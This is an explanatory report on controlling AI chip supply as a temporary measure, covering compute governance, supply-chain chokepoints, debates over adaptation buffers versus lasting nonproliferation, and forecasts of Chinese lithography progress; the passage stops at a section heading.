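# Controlling AI chips as a temporary measure until defences are ready

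## Why can access to AI chips be controlled at all?

Controls on AI chips are government rules that limit who may buy or make the specialised processors that train and run advanced AI systems. The best-known began in October 2022, when the United States prohibited sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. Such controls are possible because training an advanced model and running it for millions of people takes large numbers of chips that very few companies can make. Nearly all of those companies are in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. A finished model is harder to control because it is a file, and governments have rarely managed to keep files or ideas inside a border.

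### Training a model and running it

Compute is the computing power that goes into an AI system. Researchers measure it either as the number of arithmetic operations a job takes or as a stock of chips. Since chips differ in speed, the stock is often counted in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a processor that Nvidia began selling in 2022. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents by May 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI. The unit is rough because it compares chips by their rated speed at one kind of arithmetic, and Epoch AI cautions that performance on real work can differ.

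An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its data well. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5×10<sup>26</sup> operations. After the initial training, developers refine a model with further training, which has usually needed much less compute.

Running a trained model, or "inference", means computing its answer to an input. One copy needs far fewer chips than training did. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates perhaps a few dozen for a frontier model. But a popular service runs many copies at once, and most AI compute in the world goes to running models rather than training them.

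Compute matters this much because models have become more capable as developers trained them with more of it. Researchers have found "scaling laws", in which a model's prediction error L falls as a power of the training compute C, roughly L ∝ C<sup>−α</sup> for some small positive α, so each doubling of compute cuts the error by about the same proportion. The laws are much less reliable for predicting when a particular skill will appear. Developers responded by spending more on compute, and the amount used in notable training runs doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023. The computing power that a dollar buys took two years or more to double, so most of the growth came from buying more chips, and developers who cannot buy them in bulk fall behind at the frontier.

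The split between training and running also limits what chip controls can do. They affect training a frontier model and serving it to a large public much more than they affect a person who already has a copy of the weights and wants to run the model on a small scale. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue for acting early, at the development stage, because nobody can reliably find every computer running a leaked or stolen model. They also concede that some specialised systems perform impressively on little compute, and chip controls would mostly miss those.

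### One chip's route from design to data centre

Nvidia's B300, a recent data-centre chip, passes through six stages, and at each of them a few suppliers dominate.

Nvidia designs AI chips but does not manufacture them. By Epoch AI's count, its designs account for over 60% of total AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest. Gizmodo gives Nvidia's rivals only a 10% share, but that figure covers only GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells), so it excludes Google's and Amazon's own chips, which are of other types.

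A factory needs lithography machines to print a chip's design with light onto a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, one layer at a time. The finest layers of the most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print the other layers, which are still the majority. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and holds about 83% of the lithography market, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. It shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025. So few can supply the world because a current model can process 230 wafers an hour, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to the same report, which suggests how large a supply chain a rival would need. EUV took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

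Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) then fabricates the B300's processor on what the industry calls a 4-nanometre process. The number no longer refers to the size of anything on the chip; a smaller number means a newer generation. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's fabrication at the advanced generations. Counterpoint Research put TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, advanced or not, at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6% for Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC.

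The processor would sit idle much of the time without fast memory beside it. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips, and a B300 carries 288 gigabytes of it, about twice as much as Nvidia's earlier H200. Three companies make nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. By the end of 2025, HBM had grown to about two-thirds of the component cost of a leading AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

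TSMC packages the processor and the memory stacks together by setting them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows far more connections between them than ordinary packaging can. TSMC calls this technique CoWoS and, according to Epoch AI, essentially controls the world's capacity for it. It takes roughly three to four months to get from fabrication of the processor to shipment of the finished chip.

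AI chips usually end up in data centres owned by very large American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use, so a rule that binds the cloud companies also affects them.

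Stages of chip production differ in how much other industries depend on them. Manufacturers produce HBM and advanced packaging almost entirely for AI, and four American chip designers take 80–85% of the packaging. The same four take only about 11% of the most advanced processor wafers, and most of the rest go into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. Restricting a country's access to HBM therefore affects little besides AI, while cutting it off from advanced fabrication also affects its phone makers.

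### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, gave the standard account of why compute is practical to govern. They argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is concentrated. They also rate compute against the other ingredients of AI and against the finished model, based on their own judgement rather than measurements.

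| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large concentrations of AI chips can be detected because of their size, whereas a person can carry a dataset or an algorithm on a small drive. AI supercomputers were described in early 2024 as having tens of thousands of chips and drawing up to dozens of megawatts. A year later, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) described systems with more than 100,000 chips and the power consumption of a medium-sized city. Buildings like that need permits, cooling plant and grid connections, and many of them show up in satellite images. Even outsiders with no official powers can find and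 study them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of global AI compute, and its researchers have estimated the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. An owner could still hide a site underground or inside another industrial plant, at extra expense. Finding a data centre also does not reveal what its chips are doing, which requires reports from the owner or an inspection of the machines.

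Access to AI chips can be controlled because chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep others from using them, in the last resort by unplugging them. A chip that is busy with one user's job also cannot do another's at the same time. Published data and algorithms are much harder to control, because they can be copied almost for free, one leaked copy of an algorithm is enough to use it, and taking down the original does not recall the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips can be smuggled, and one estimate, with wide uncertainty, is that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024. That is a serious leak but a small part of the world's stock, and Epoch AI thinks smuggling is unlikely to reach the millions of chips needed to come close to what the large American companies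 have.

AI chips are quantifiable. Officials can count them and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, which lets them write rules with numerical limits. Nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's talent. Computing power is easy to measure for an owner, or for an inspector with access. It is harder for outsiders, since companies do not disclose exact sales for most chips, and Epoch AI describes its own totals as estimates, often with significant uncertainty. Sastry and colleagues therefore go a little far when they write that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified".

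The fourth property, concentrated supply, strengthens the other three because a government that wants to track chips or keep them from certain destinations can start with a handful of sellers. The supply of the best trained models is also concentrated, since few companies can build them, but only while the weights stay secret.

### The kinds of control

Governments have used these properties in three main ways. Export licensing requires sellers to get permission before shipping listed products to certain buyers. The American rules of 2022 and 2023 covered data-centre AI chips but made exceptions for consumer chips, and later rules extended the restrictions to HBM. Limits on chipmaking machines restrict a country's ability to make its own chips. These limits are partial. Tom's Hardware reports that a third of the machines ASML sold in 2025 still went to China, for factories making older generations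 of chips. Reporting thresholds require developers to tell the government about large projects but don't block anyone's access to chips. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations for a training run, or 10<sup>23</sup> for a model trained mainly on biological sequences, and also covered large computing clusters. No publicly known model had reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations when Sastry and colleagues wrote, but Grok 4 has since used five times that amount. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act set its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

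### Why concentration can change

Three of the four properties come from the hardware. A large cluster is easy to notice and its chips can be counted, no matter who built it, and its holder can always keep others from using it. The fourth property, concentration, depends on the market, and Sastry and colleagues say it could change over time.

Concentration has been rising at some stages of the supply chain. TSMC's share of contract chipmaking rose from 65% in the second quarter of 2024 to 75% in the third quarter of 2026, and the five American data-centre owners' share of AI compute rose from 63% to 71% in under two years. At other stages, shares have shifted between companies. SK Hynix's share of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) market fell from 64% to 50% in the year to mid-2026, while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%. Google's chips are gaining share at the design stage. The computing power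 shipped by Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Shifts like these need not weaken anyone's controls, since SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, and Google and Nvidia are both American. A capable supplier outside the controlling governments' reach would weaken the controls, and China has made a small start towards one. In the year to mid-2026, the Chinese company CXMT went from 4% to 10% of the market for DRAM, the ordinary memory from which manufacturers build HBM. Making DRAM is not the same as making competitive HBM, but a company would have to learn to make DRAM first.

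Suppliers multiply partly because shortages raise prices, which pays for new capacity. TSMC's packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and it eased as the company expanded. Memory then became the main bottleneck, and large customers have reportedly offered to finance new production lines for SK Hynix. Most of this money goes to the firms already in the lead. Buyers cut off by controls have a different motive to support domestic suppliers, since they will accept a worse or more expensive product if they can't get any other, though how much the controls have sped this up is disputed. These buyers may also find a way around a chokepoint without reproducing the restricted technology. Some analysts argue that chipmakers could produce high-end chips without EUV, though considerably less efficiently, and a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip appeared in Huawei phones in 2023.

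Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power inside China, at least by rated speed, after tighter American rules interrupted Nvidia's sales there. Chinese companies' share of the world's compute was still falling when this happened. But while the United States can try to count Huawei's chips, it can't withhold them from Chinese buyers.

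## What is the argument that the controls need only last for a time?

Chinese-made chips are one reason to expect American controls to weaken. Another is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less compute, so a given limit on chips prevents less each year. Some people conclude that such controls are not worth having. The argument for temporary controls accepts that they will fail eventually, and holds that they need to work only until society can cope with the capabilities in question. It has six premises:

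1. At some level of ability, AI would make it much easier for a small group to cause mass harm, for instance by hacking critical infrastructure or building a new biological weapon.
2. Some people would try, and today's defences would not reliably stop them.
3. When a model first reaches that level, building it takes so many advanced chips that few organisations can do it, and the governments that control the chip supply can influence which ones.
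4. The cost of reaching the same level then falls, so no tolerable control can keep it from everyone for good.
5. People can build and deploy defences that make the spread of the capability bearable.
6. With the delay that controls provide, they can finish this work before the capability reaches the people who would misuse it.

The conclusion is that governments should control access to chips now, use the delay to build defences, and relax the controls once the defences are in place. This follows only if the controls also do less harm than they prevent. The premises come from several authors, not all of whom were thinking of chips.

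### Where the premises came from

*Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, centres on the idea that controlling chips may be practical only for a limited period. Heim, who was then studying compute at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thought that fewer than 100 organisations in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were using more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time. A regulator could keep a register of so few organisations. But training methods were improving, and Wiblin and Harris wrote that in "a decade or two" a home computer might do what had once taken a supercomputer. By then, tracking every dangerous collection of chips would be impractical and invasive. Heim claimed only that limits on access would buy "a couple of more years".

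Wiblin imagined that governments and large companies would next run "sentinel AIs" to watch the internet and stop attacks by weaker models. Heim thought the defence might involve more human work than that, but he saw the same reason for hope. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing faster than the compute needed for a given ability was falling, so the big players' models should stay ahead. Society could never relax, though, because it would have to keep the better models indefinitely. Wiblin and Harris reported that both Heim and Wiblin found the prospect more terrifying than reassuring.

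*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes defences that depend much less on a permanent lead. Heim co-wrote the paper, which starts from the same fall in costs. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3.

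Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability without changing the capability or how far it has spread. They trace harm through five stages: development of the capability, diffusion, dangerous use, initial harm, and wider effects. Chip controls act on the first two stages and adaptation acts on the other three. They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. For an attack on a power grid, avoidance means making an attempt less likely through better detection and prosecution of intruders. Defence means making the attempt fail, for example with AI tools that find and patch software flaws. Remedy means limiting the damage if the attack succeeds, through backup generators in hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid.

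That makes the fifth premise easier to believe, since defences need not stop every attack. The sixth is harder to believe. Adapting means repeatedly identifying a risk, choosing a response, putting it in place and measuring whether it works, and Bernardi and colleagues concede that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. A shorter companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offers road safety as a success: deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. But cars had been killing people for decades by then, so while the example is good evidence that societies adapt to dangerous technologies, it is no evidence that they do so in advance. A better precedent, though a small one, is that two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, paid for work on hardening infrastructure against cyberattack because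 they expected AI tools that find software flaws to become widespread.

### Adaptation buffers

In 2025 Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had sat on OpenAI's board, named this period in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that AI could soon make catastrophic attacks easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society is not set up to stop them. But she rejects the usual conclusion that only strict and lasting limits on access can manage the danger.

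Toner's argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns whichever models are the most capable at the moment. Training those takes more and more compute, so a government interested in them can concentrate on the largest clusters. The 1,386 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had a frontier target in mind when they asked for tools to slow automated AI development if necessary. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the American power grid. The first model to reach that level may be enormously expensive, but matching it soon becomes cheap. Toner writes that a capability that requires a world-class computing cluster often requires only a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Terrorism is a fixed-capability concern, because a terrorist needs only a model that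 is good enough, not the best in the world.

She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its general availability. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models' skills into widely used security software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She says that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and that these are sketches.

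Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer: limited, targeted delay, and better forecasting, which lets preparation start sooner. Developers already create some delay by keeping their newest models private, so openly available equivalents appear months or years later. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has suggested a much less targeted delay, temporarily cutting the world's available compute. To help with forecasting, AI companies test how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. Based on those tests, Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

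Chip controls fit this argument less well than its premises suggest. Toner says that export controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but far more realistic for limiting how many players can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. The controls could still indirectly delay the spread of a given capability, because if fewer organisations can train a model near the frontier, fewer can publish one or have one stolen. This indirect effect is plausible but weaker than the controls' direct effect on frontier development, and a single developer can undo it by releasing its model's weights.

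She also acknowledges that the strategy might fail if several new threats arrive within a few years of each other, or if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She does not extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control, because humans have long experience with people misusing new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

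### Three dates

The argument is easier to check with three dates, whose labels are this report's own. T-show is the date on which someone first demonstrates a dangerous capability. T-spread is the date on which a particular actor of concern, such as a criminal gang, first has it. T-ready is the date by which defenders have deployed enough protection that the gang's access to the capability no longer threatens catastrophe. The window is the time from T-show to T-spread. The controls work as a bridge if T-ready comes no later than T-spread.

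Suppose, with invented dates, that a laboratory demonstrates a model in January 2030 that can break into the control systems of most waterworks. The waterworks need 18 months to protect themselves, provided they can use the model to find their own weaknesses. Without chip controls, a criminal gang would have an equivalent model after 12 months. Controls delay the gang by nine months, so it gets its model three months after the waterworks are protected.

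| Invented case | T-ready | T-spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | July 2031 | January 2031 | Exposed for 6 months |
| Controls; defenders keep access | July 2031 | October 2031 | Ready 3 months early |
| Controls; defenders wait a year for access | July 2032 | October 2031 | Exposed for 9 months |
| No controls; a forecast lets work start 8 months before T-show | November 2030 | January 2031 | Ready 2 months early |

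If controls delay T-spread by *a* months and T-ready by *b* months, they help only when *a* is greater than *b*. In the third case, the waterworks would have been better off without controls. In the last case, there are no controls, but the waterworks are safe because they started early. This is why Toner gives forecasting as much weight as delay.

The third case is plausible. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity, to a small group of organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Lawfare reports that in June the Trump administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred the public release of a new OpenAI model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. A ban that broad can also stop defensive work, though a few weeks is a small *b*. Even without a ban, most decision-makers lack what they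 need to prepare, except for the few with access to the most powerful models, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Chip export rules restrict defenders in friendly countries less than such a ban does, since a hospital there can still rent access to a model. Hospitals in the restricted country are worse off, and an attack on them may spread to other countries.

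Even if *b* is zero, the bridge can fail if nobody uses the time to prepare. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares this with China's "zero Covid" policy. After the first lockdowns, people in China could travel freely inside the country for two years. But the Chinese vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA ones, many elderly people did not take them, and a devastating wave of deaths followed when the policy ended. China had delayed T-spread by years but had done too little to bring T-ready forward. Ee and Kraprayoon fear the same for organisations such as hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which have chronically underinvested in security. Giving them a powerful model is not enough, because they also need staff who can supervise it and tests to show that it won't disrupt a working system. T-ready for a hospital may therefore come long after T-ready for a large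 software company.

### The case for lasting nonproliferation

Everything so far assumes that T-ready exists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this for the two most feared kinds of attack, engineered pathogens and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A pathogen keeps replicating while researchers look for a cure, and many familiar viruses still have none. Software in critical infrastructure goes unpatched for years, sometimes decades, because operators cannot interrupt the service, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other equipment depends on the old version. Defenders have to fix every vulnerability because an attacker needs only one. The paper also cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American attempt to build a shield against nuclear missiles, which cost a great deal of money but left offence as dominant as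 before.

If defence cannot catch up, a temporary control only postpones the catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that identify each chip and its recipient, and inspectors would check each chip's location against the records. New firmware could let a chip estimate its location from signal delays and shut down in the wrong country. Developers would guard model weights well enough to stop terrorists and disaffected employees, though not the best intelligence services. They would also check the identity of customers who want dangerous capabilities. An international agreement would ban publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

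Critics of the proposal tend to overlook two of its strengths. First, it does not rely on chip controls alone. A terrorist group that can neither download a model's weights nor get past the safeguards of a public service has to train its own model, which takes skill as well as hardware. Second, some of the controls could become stronger over time, because chips wear out or become obsolete quickly and each new generation can have better security built in. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to cooperate out of self-interest, since no great power gains from armed terrorists. The United States, for example, helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed.

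The difficulty is still that the compute needed for a given capability falls over time. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. That is a good reason to expect controls to work at the frontier, but the compute needed for any one dangerous skill can still fall steadily, and after enough of a fall inspectors would have to check people's gaming computers. Toner reads the paper as calling for indefinite limits, which she thinks would be both ineffective and damaging to freedom. She also suspects that many other people who talk of nonproliferation are privately thinking of a delay of a year or two, which would make their position closer to hers than it sounds.

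### The case for resilience without extraordinary powers

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, approach the argument as opponents of what they call extraordinary interventions. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people on the basis of harms not yet demonstrated, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They set out their general view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal", and applied it to misuse in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

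Some argue that nonproliferation buys a few months at most, because openly available models trail the best closed ones by no more than that. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models lag by about eight months, which is longer but still short. A government determined to prevent proliferation would have to restrict open-weight models as well as chips, then limit who may use closed models, and might end up licensing what researchers can publish. All of this would depend on a single chokepoint, and one discovery that made training much cheaper could undo it. If officials had neglected other defences in the meantime, the damage would be worse than if they had never had the controls.

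Kapoor and Narayanan draw their positive evidence mostly from computer security. When the internet was young, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and automating their testing, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Some of the automated testing tools have for years been far better at finding flaws than any unaided human. Anyone can download them, but they have mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems best. In biology, Kapoor and Narayanan would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which works whether or not an attacker used AI.

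These critics accept that the early years of the internet were painful, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time. They say governments neglect resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. The American federal government is bad at this, while a president can restrict a company with an order. If that is right, resilience is unlikely to arrive within a few months of a dangerous capability, and a delay would be worth having, which weakens the critics' case. It equally weakens the case for temporary controls, because their supporters need the same government to finish the same work by a deadline.

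The two camps may disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan call chip export controls a modest intervention about which reasonable people can disagree. They also accept that voluntary pre-release testing of models, done well, could give defenders more time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", but object when preserving the status quo becomes an aim in itself. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available and want resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence, to become the central one.

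### Where the three positions part

- **Can defences catch up at all?** Hendrycks and colleagues doubt it for pathogens and critical infrastructure, but they accept that software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, can be more resilient. The answer may differ between a browser and a waterworks, and again between either of them and a virus.
- **How long is the window?** The estimates in circulation run from a few months to two decades, partly because they measure different things. Kapoor and Narayanan are comparing closed models with publicly available ones. Wiblin and Harris meant the time until someone could train a dangerous model at home.
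- **Do the controls delay attackers more than defenders?** This is the comparison of *a* with *b*, and it depends on the design of each control. A rule that lets a water company use a model and keeps a gang from it is better than one that shuts out both.
- **Would anyone use the time?** Ee and Kraprayoon want a government-backed programme, on the scale of the American effort to produce Covid vaccines, to run alongside restricted access. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that restrictions are so much easier to impose that governments will stop there.
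- **Would temporary powers end?** Precedents point both ways. The United States eventually dropped most of its restrictions on encryption software, after court rulings and a change of policy. Terrorist attacks with dynamite, on the other hand, led to an expansion of the FBI's surveillance, and Kapoor and Narayanan cite that as a case in which the public accepted the new powers.

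## How long would a newcomer need to make leading-edge chips?

Chip controls stop working against a country once it can make enough good chips for itself. China is the restricted country closest to doing that, and lithography machines are the hardest thing for it to replace. The most detailed public forecast is the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, written with the publication The Substrate. Its base rates suggest that Chinese DUV machines capable of making 7-nanometre chips will reach large-scale commercial use between 2032 and 2038, and Chinese EUV machines between 2037 and 2044. These dates are based almost entirely on the history of ASML, whose engineers worked without the help AI can now give.

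### How an EUV machine prints a pattern

Lithography works rather like a slide projector, except that the optics shrink the image. Light picks up a circuit pattern from a master plate, called a mask, and lands on a wafer coated with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light touches it. How fine a pattern one exposure can print depends on the wavelength of the light (λ) and on the numerical aperture (NA), which measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus on the wafer:

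smallest half-pitch = k × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. For a single exposure, k cannot physically go below 0.25. Immersion DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35. Their limit is therefore 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. Standard EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 10 nanometres.

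Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors where a DUV machine uses lenses. It prints a pattern in five steps:

1. **Tin.** A nozzle shoots tiny droplets of molten tin across a vacuum chamber, about 50,000 of them a second.
2. **Laser.** A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, and a much stronger pulse then hits the disc.
3. **Plasma.** The tin becomes a plasma at around 200,000 degrees Celsius and gives off EUV light.
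4. **Mirrors.** A curved mirror collects the light. Further mirrors direct it onto the mask, which is itself a mirror, and then shrink the pattern onto the wafer. Each mirror reflects at most about 70% of the light, so after ten reflections less than 3% remains (0.7<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.028).
5. **Wafer stage.** A moving table carries the wafer under the beam while the mask moves in step with it. The table has to place each new layer within a few nanometres of the layer below, and engineers call any error in this "overlay".

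The factory then develops the photoresist, etches the pattern into the wafer and starts on the next layer. The droplet rate and the temperature come from Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), which also reports that the mirrors take months to make.

### Light, a working chip and commercial production

A laboratory that produces EUV light has got the tin, the laser and the plasma to work, but it may still have no mirrors good enough to form an image. To make a working chip, it needs the whole machine, a suitable mask and photoresist, and all the other steps of chipmaking. These have to succeed only once, and most of the wafer can be scrap.

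Commercial production means doing this day and night at a price customers will pay. Photoresist needs a certain dose of light per square centimetre, so a weak light source slows the machine. A source that fails every few days stops the line. If the chips come out faulty, the factory's engineers have to work out whether the lithography machine or one of the hundreds of other process steps caused the fault. That takes a lot of wafers and prompt help from the toolmaker. TSMC's head of EUV described his people and ASML's as "one team".

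ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, shipped demonstration machines from 2006 and had a full prototype in 2010, but the first commercial chips came in 2019. TSMC, Intel and Samsung all invested in the company to keep the work going. Canon and Nikon also tried to develop EUV but never produced a profitable machine. When someone announces a Chinese EUV "breakthrough", it matters which stage they mean, because a working prototype can come more than a decade before commercial chips.

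### Reaching 7 nanometres without EUV

A chipmaker can get past the 36-nanometre limit of DUV by making a single layer in several passes, a technique called multipatterning. The simplest way is to split a dense pattern into two or more sparse ones and print each in the gaps left by the earlier ones.

Another method needs fewer exposures. The chipmaker prints a set of lines, deposits a thin film along both sides of each, and strips away the printed lines, leaving two thin lines for each original. Doing this twice turns lines 80 nanometres apart into lines 20 nanometres apart. Further exposures then cut the lines to length. TSMC used multipatterning for its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses it now.

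Exposing a layer several times takes more machine time. ASML's best immersion machines expose 330 wafers an hour with an overlay error of 2.5 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. If a layer needs four exposures, such a machine can finish that layer on only about 80 wafers an hour. Each exposure also adds etching and cleaning, and more chances to misalign the pattern or introduce a defect.

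Defects ruin a greater share of large chips than small ones, and AI processors are large. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of good chips of area A is roughly e<sup>−DA</sup>. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor that measures 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those work, D is about 0.26 per square centimetre, and only 12% of chips measuring 800 square millimetres would work on the same production line.

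TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) reached a similar view from a teardown. SMIC's newest process, N+3, makes a production-quality phone processor, but TechInsights expected low yields for large data-centre chips and judged the process not viable for them. Huawei is using N+3 for AI chips anyway. Its 2026 model has two pieces of silicon of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 each in the previous model. With the defect density from Epoch AI's example, that change would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%. SMIC's real yields may be different, but the example shows why Huawei would accept a smaller chip.

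N+3 packs about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next generation. SMIC could increase the density with more passes, but cost and risk would rise. It also depends on imported machines for this work. China bought about 180 DUV machines from abroad between 2021 and 2024, and most Chinese production lines still run on ASML or Nikon equipment, according to a supply-chain executive cited in Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*. Domestic DUV machines would let China keep expanding 7-nanometre production if foreign sales and servicing stopped.

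### A forecast from ASML's history

The AI Futures Project uses two methods to forecast two events: Chinese DUV machines making 7-nanometre chips at large commercial scale, and Chinese EUV machines doing the same at 5 nanometres.

The industry method takes the time the world's chip industry needed to get from its first work on a technology to commercial use, and adds it to the year China began. For DUV, this took 30 years, from Nikon's delivery of a research machine in 1988 to the start of TSMC's 7-nanometre production in 2018. SMEE, the oldest Chinese lithography company, dates from 2002, which gives 2032. For a later bound, the forecast starts the industry's clock at ASML's first commercial DUV machine in 1991, a gap of 27 years, and China's at SMEE's first machine of that type in 2011, which gives 2038. For EUV, the industry took 23 years, from the founding of an American-led research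 consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5-nanometre production in 2020. China's start was either 2015, when a national plan made EUV a goal, or 2021, when Huawei and others began serious work, which gives 2038 or 2044.

The product method matches China's best machine to an old ASML machine that it resembles, then adds the number of years ASML took to advance from there. The forecast matches a 2025 DUV prototype from Yuliangsheng, a Huawei-linked company, to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML had a machine capable of making 7-nanometre chips eight years later, and TSMC was using such machines commercially after eleven years. The forecast matches a Chinese EUV prototype, also from 2025, to ASML's demonstration machines of 2008 or 2006, which came 12 or 14 years before commercial 5-nanometre chips.

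| Machine and method | Earliest | Latest | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV for 7 nm, industry | 2002 + 30 = 2032 | 2011 + 27 = 2038 | 2035 |
| DUV for 7 nm, product | 2025 + 8 = 2033 | 2025 + 11 = 2036 | 2034–35 |
| EUV for 5 nm, industry | 2015 + 23 = 2038 | 2021 + 23 = 2044 | 2041 |
| EUV for 5 nm, product | 2025 + 12 = 2037 | 2025 + 14 = 2039 | 2038 |

The ranges are too narrow because they reflect only doubt about which years to count between, while every row assumes that China moves at the pace of ASML and its customers. If China needed two-thirds of ASML's time, the 12 years would become 8 and the EUV date would be 2033. If it needed 1.5 times as long as ASML, the date would be 2043. Either change is bigger than the two-year spread in the bottom row. The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely on the same company's history.

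The product method is probably the better of the two, since it starts from what China has built. The industry method gives SMEE credit for years in which it made almost no progress. SMEE prototyped a 90-nanometre machine in 2011 and has sold almost none since. But the product method may overstate China's progress by matching its prototype to a machine from 2006. ASML's demonstration machines came with suppliers who could make more of the parts, while the Chinese prototype relies on salvaged and second-hand ones.

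### Would China be faster or slower than ASML?

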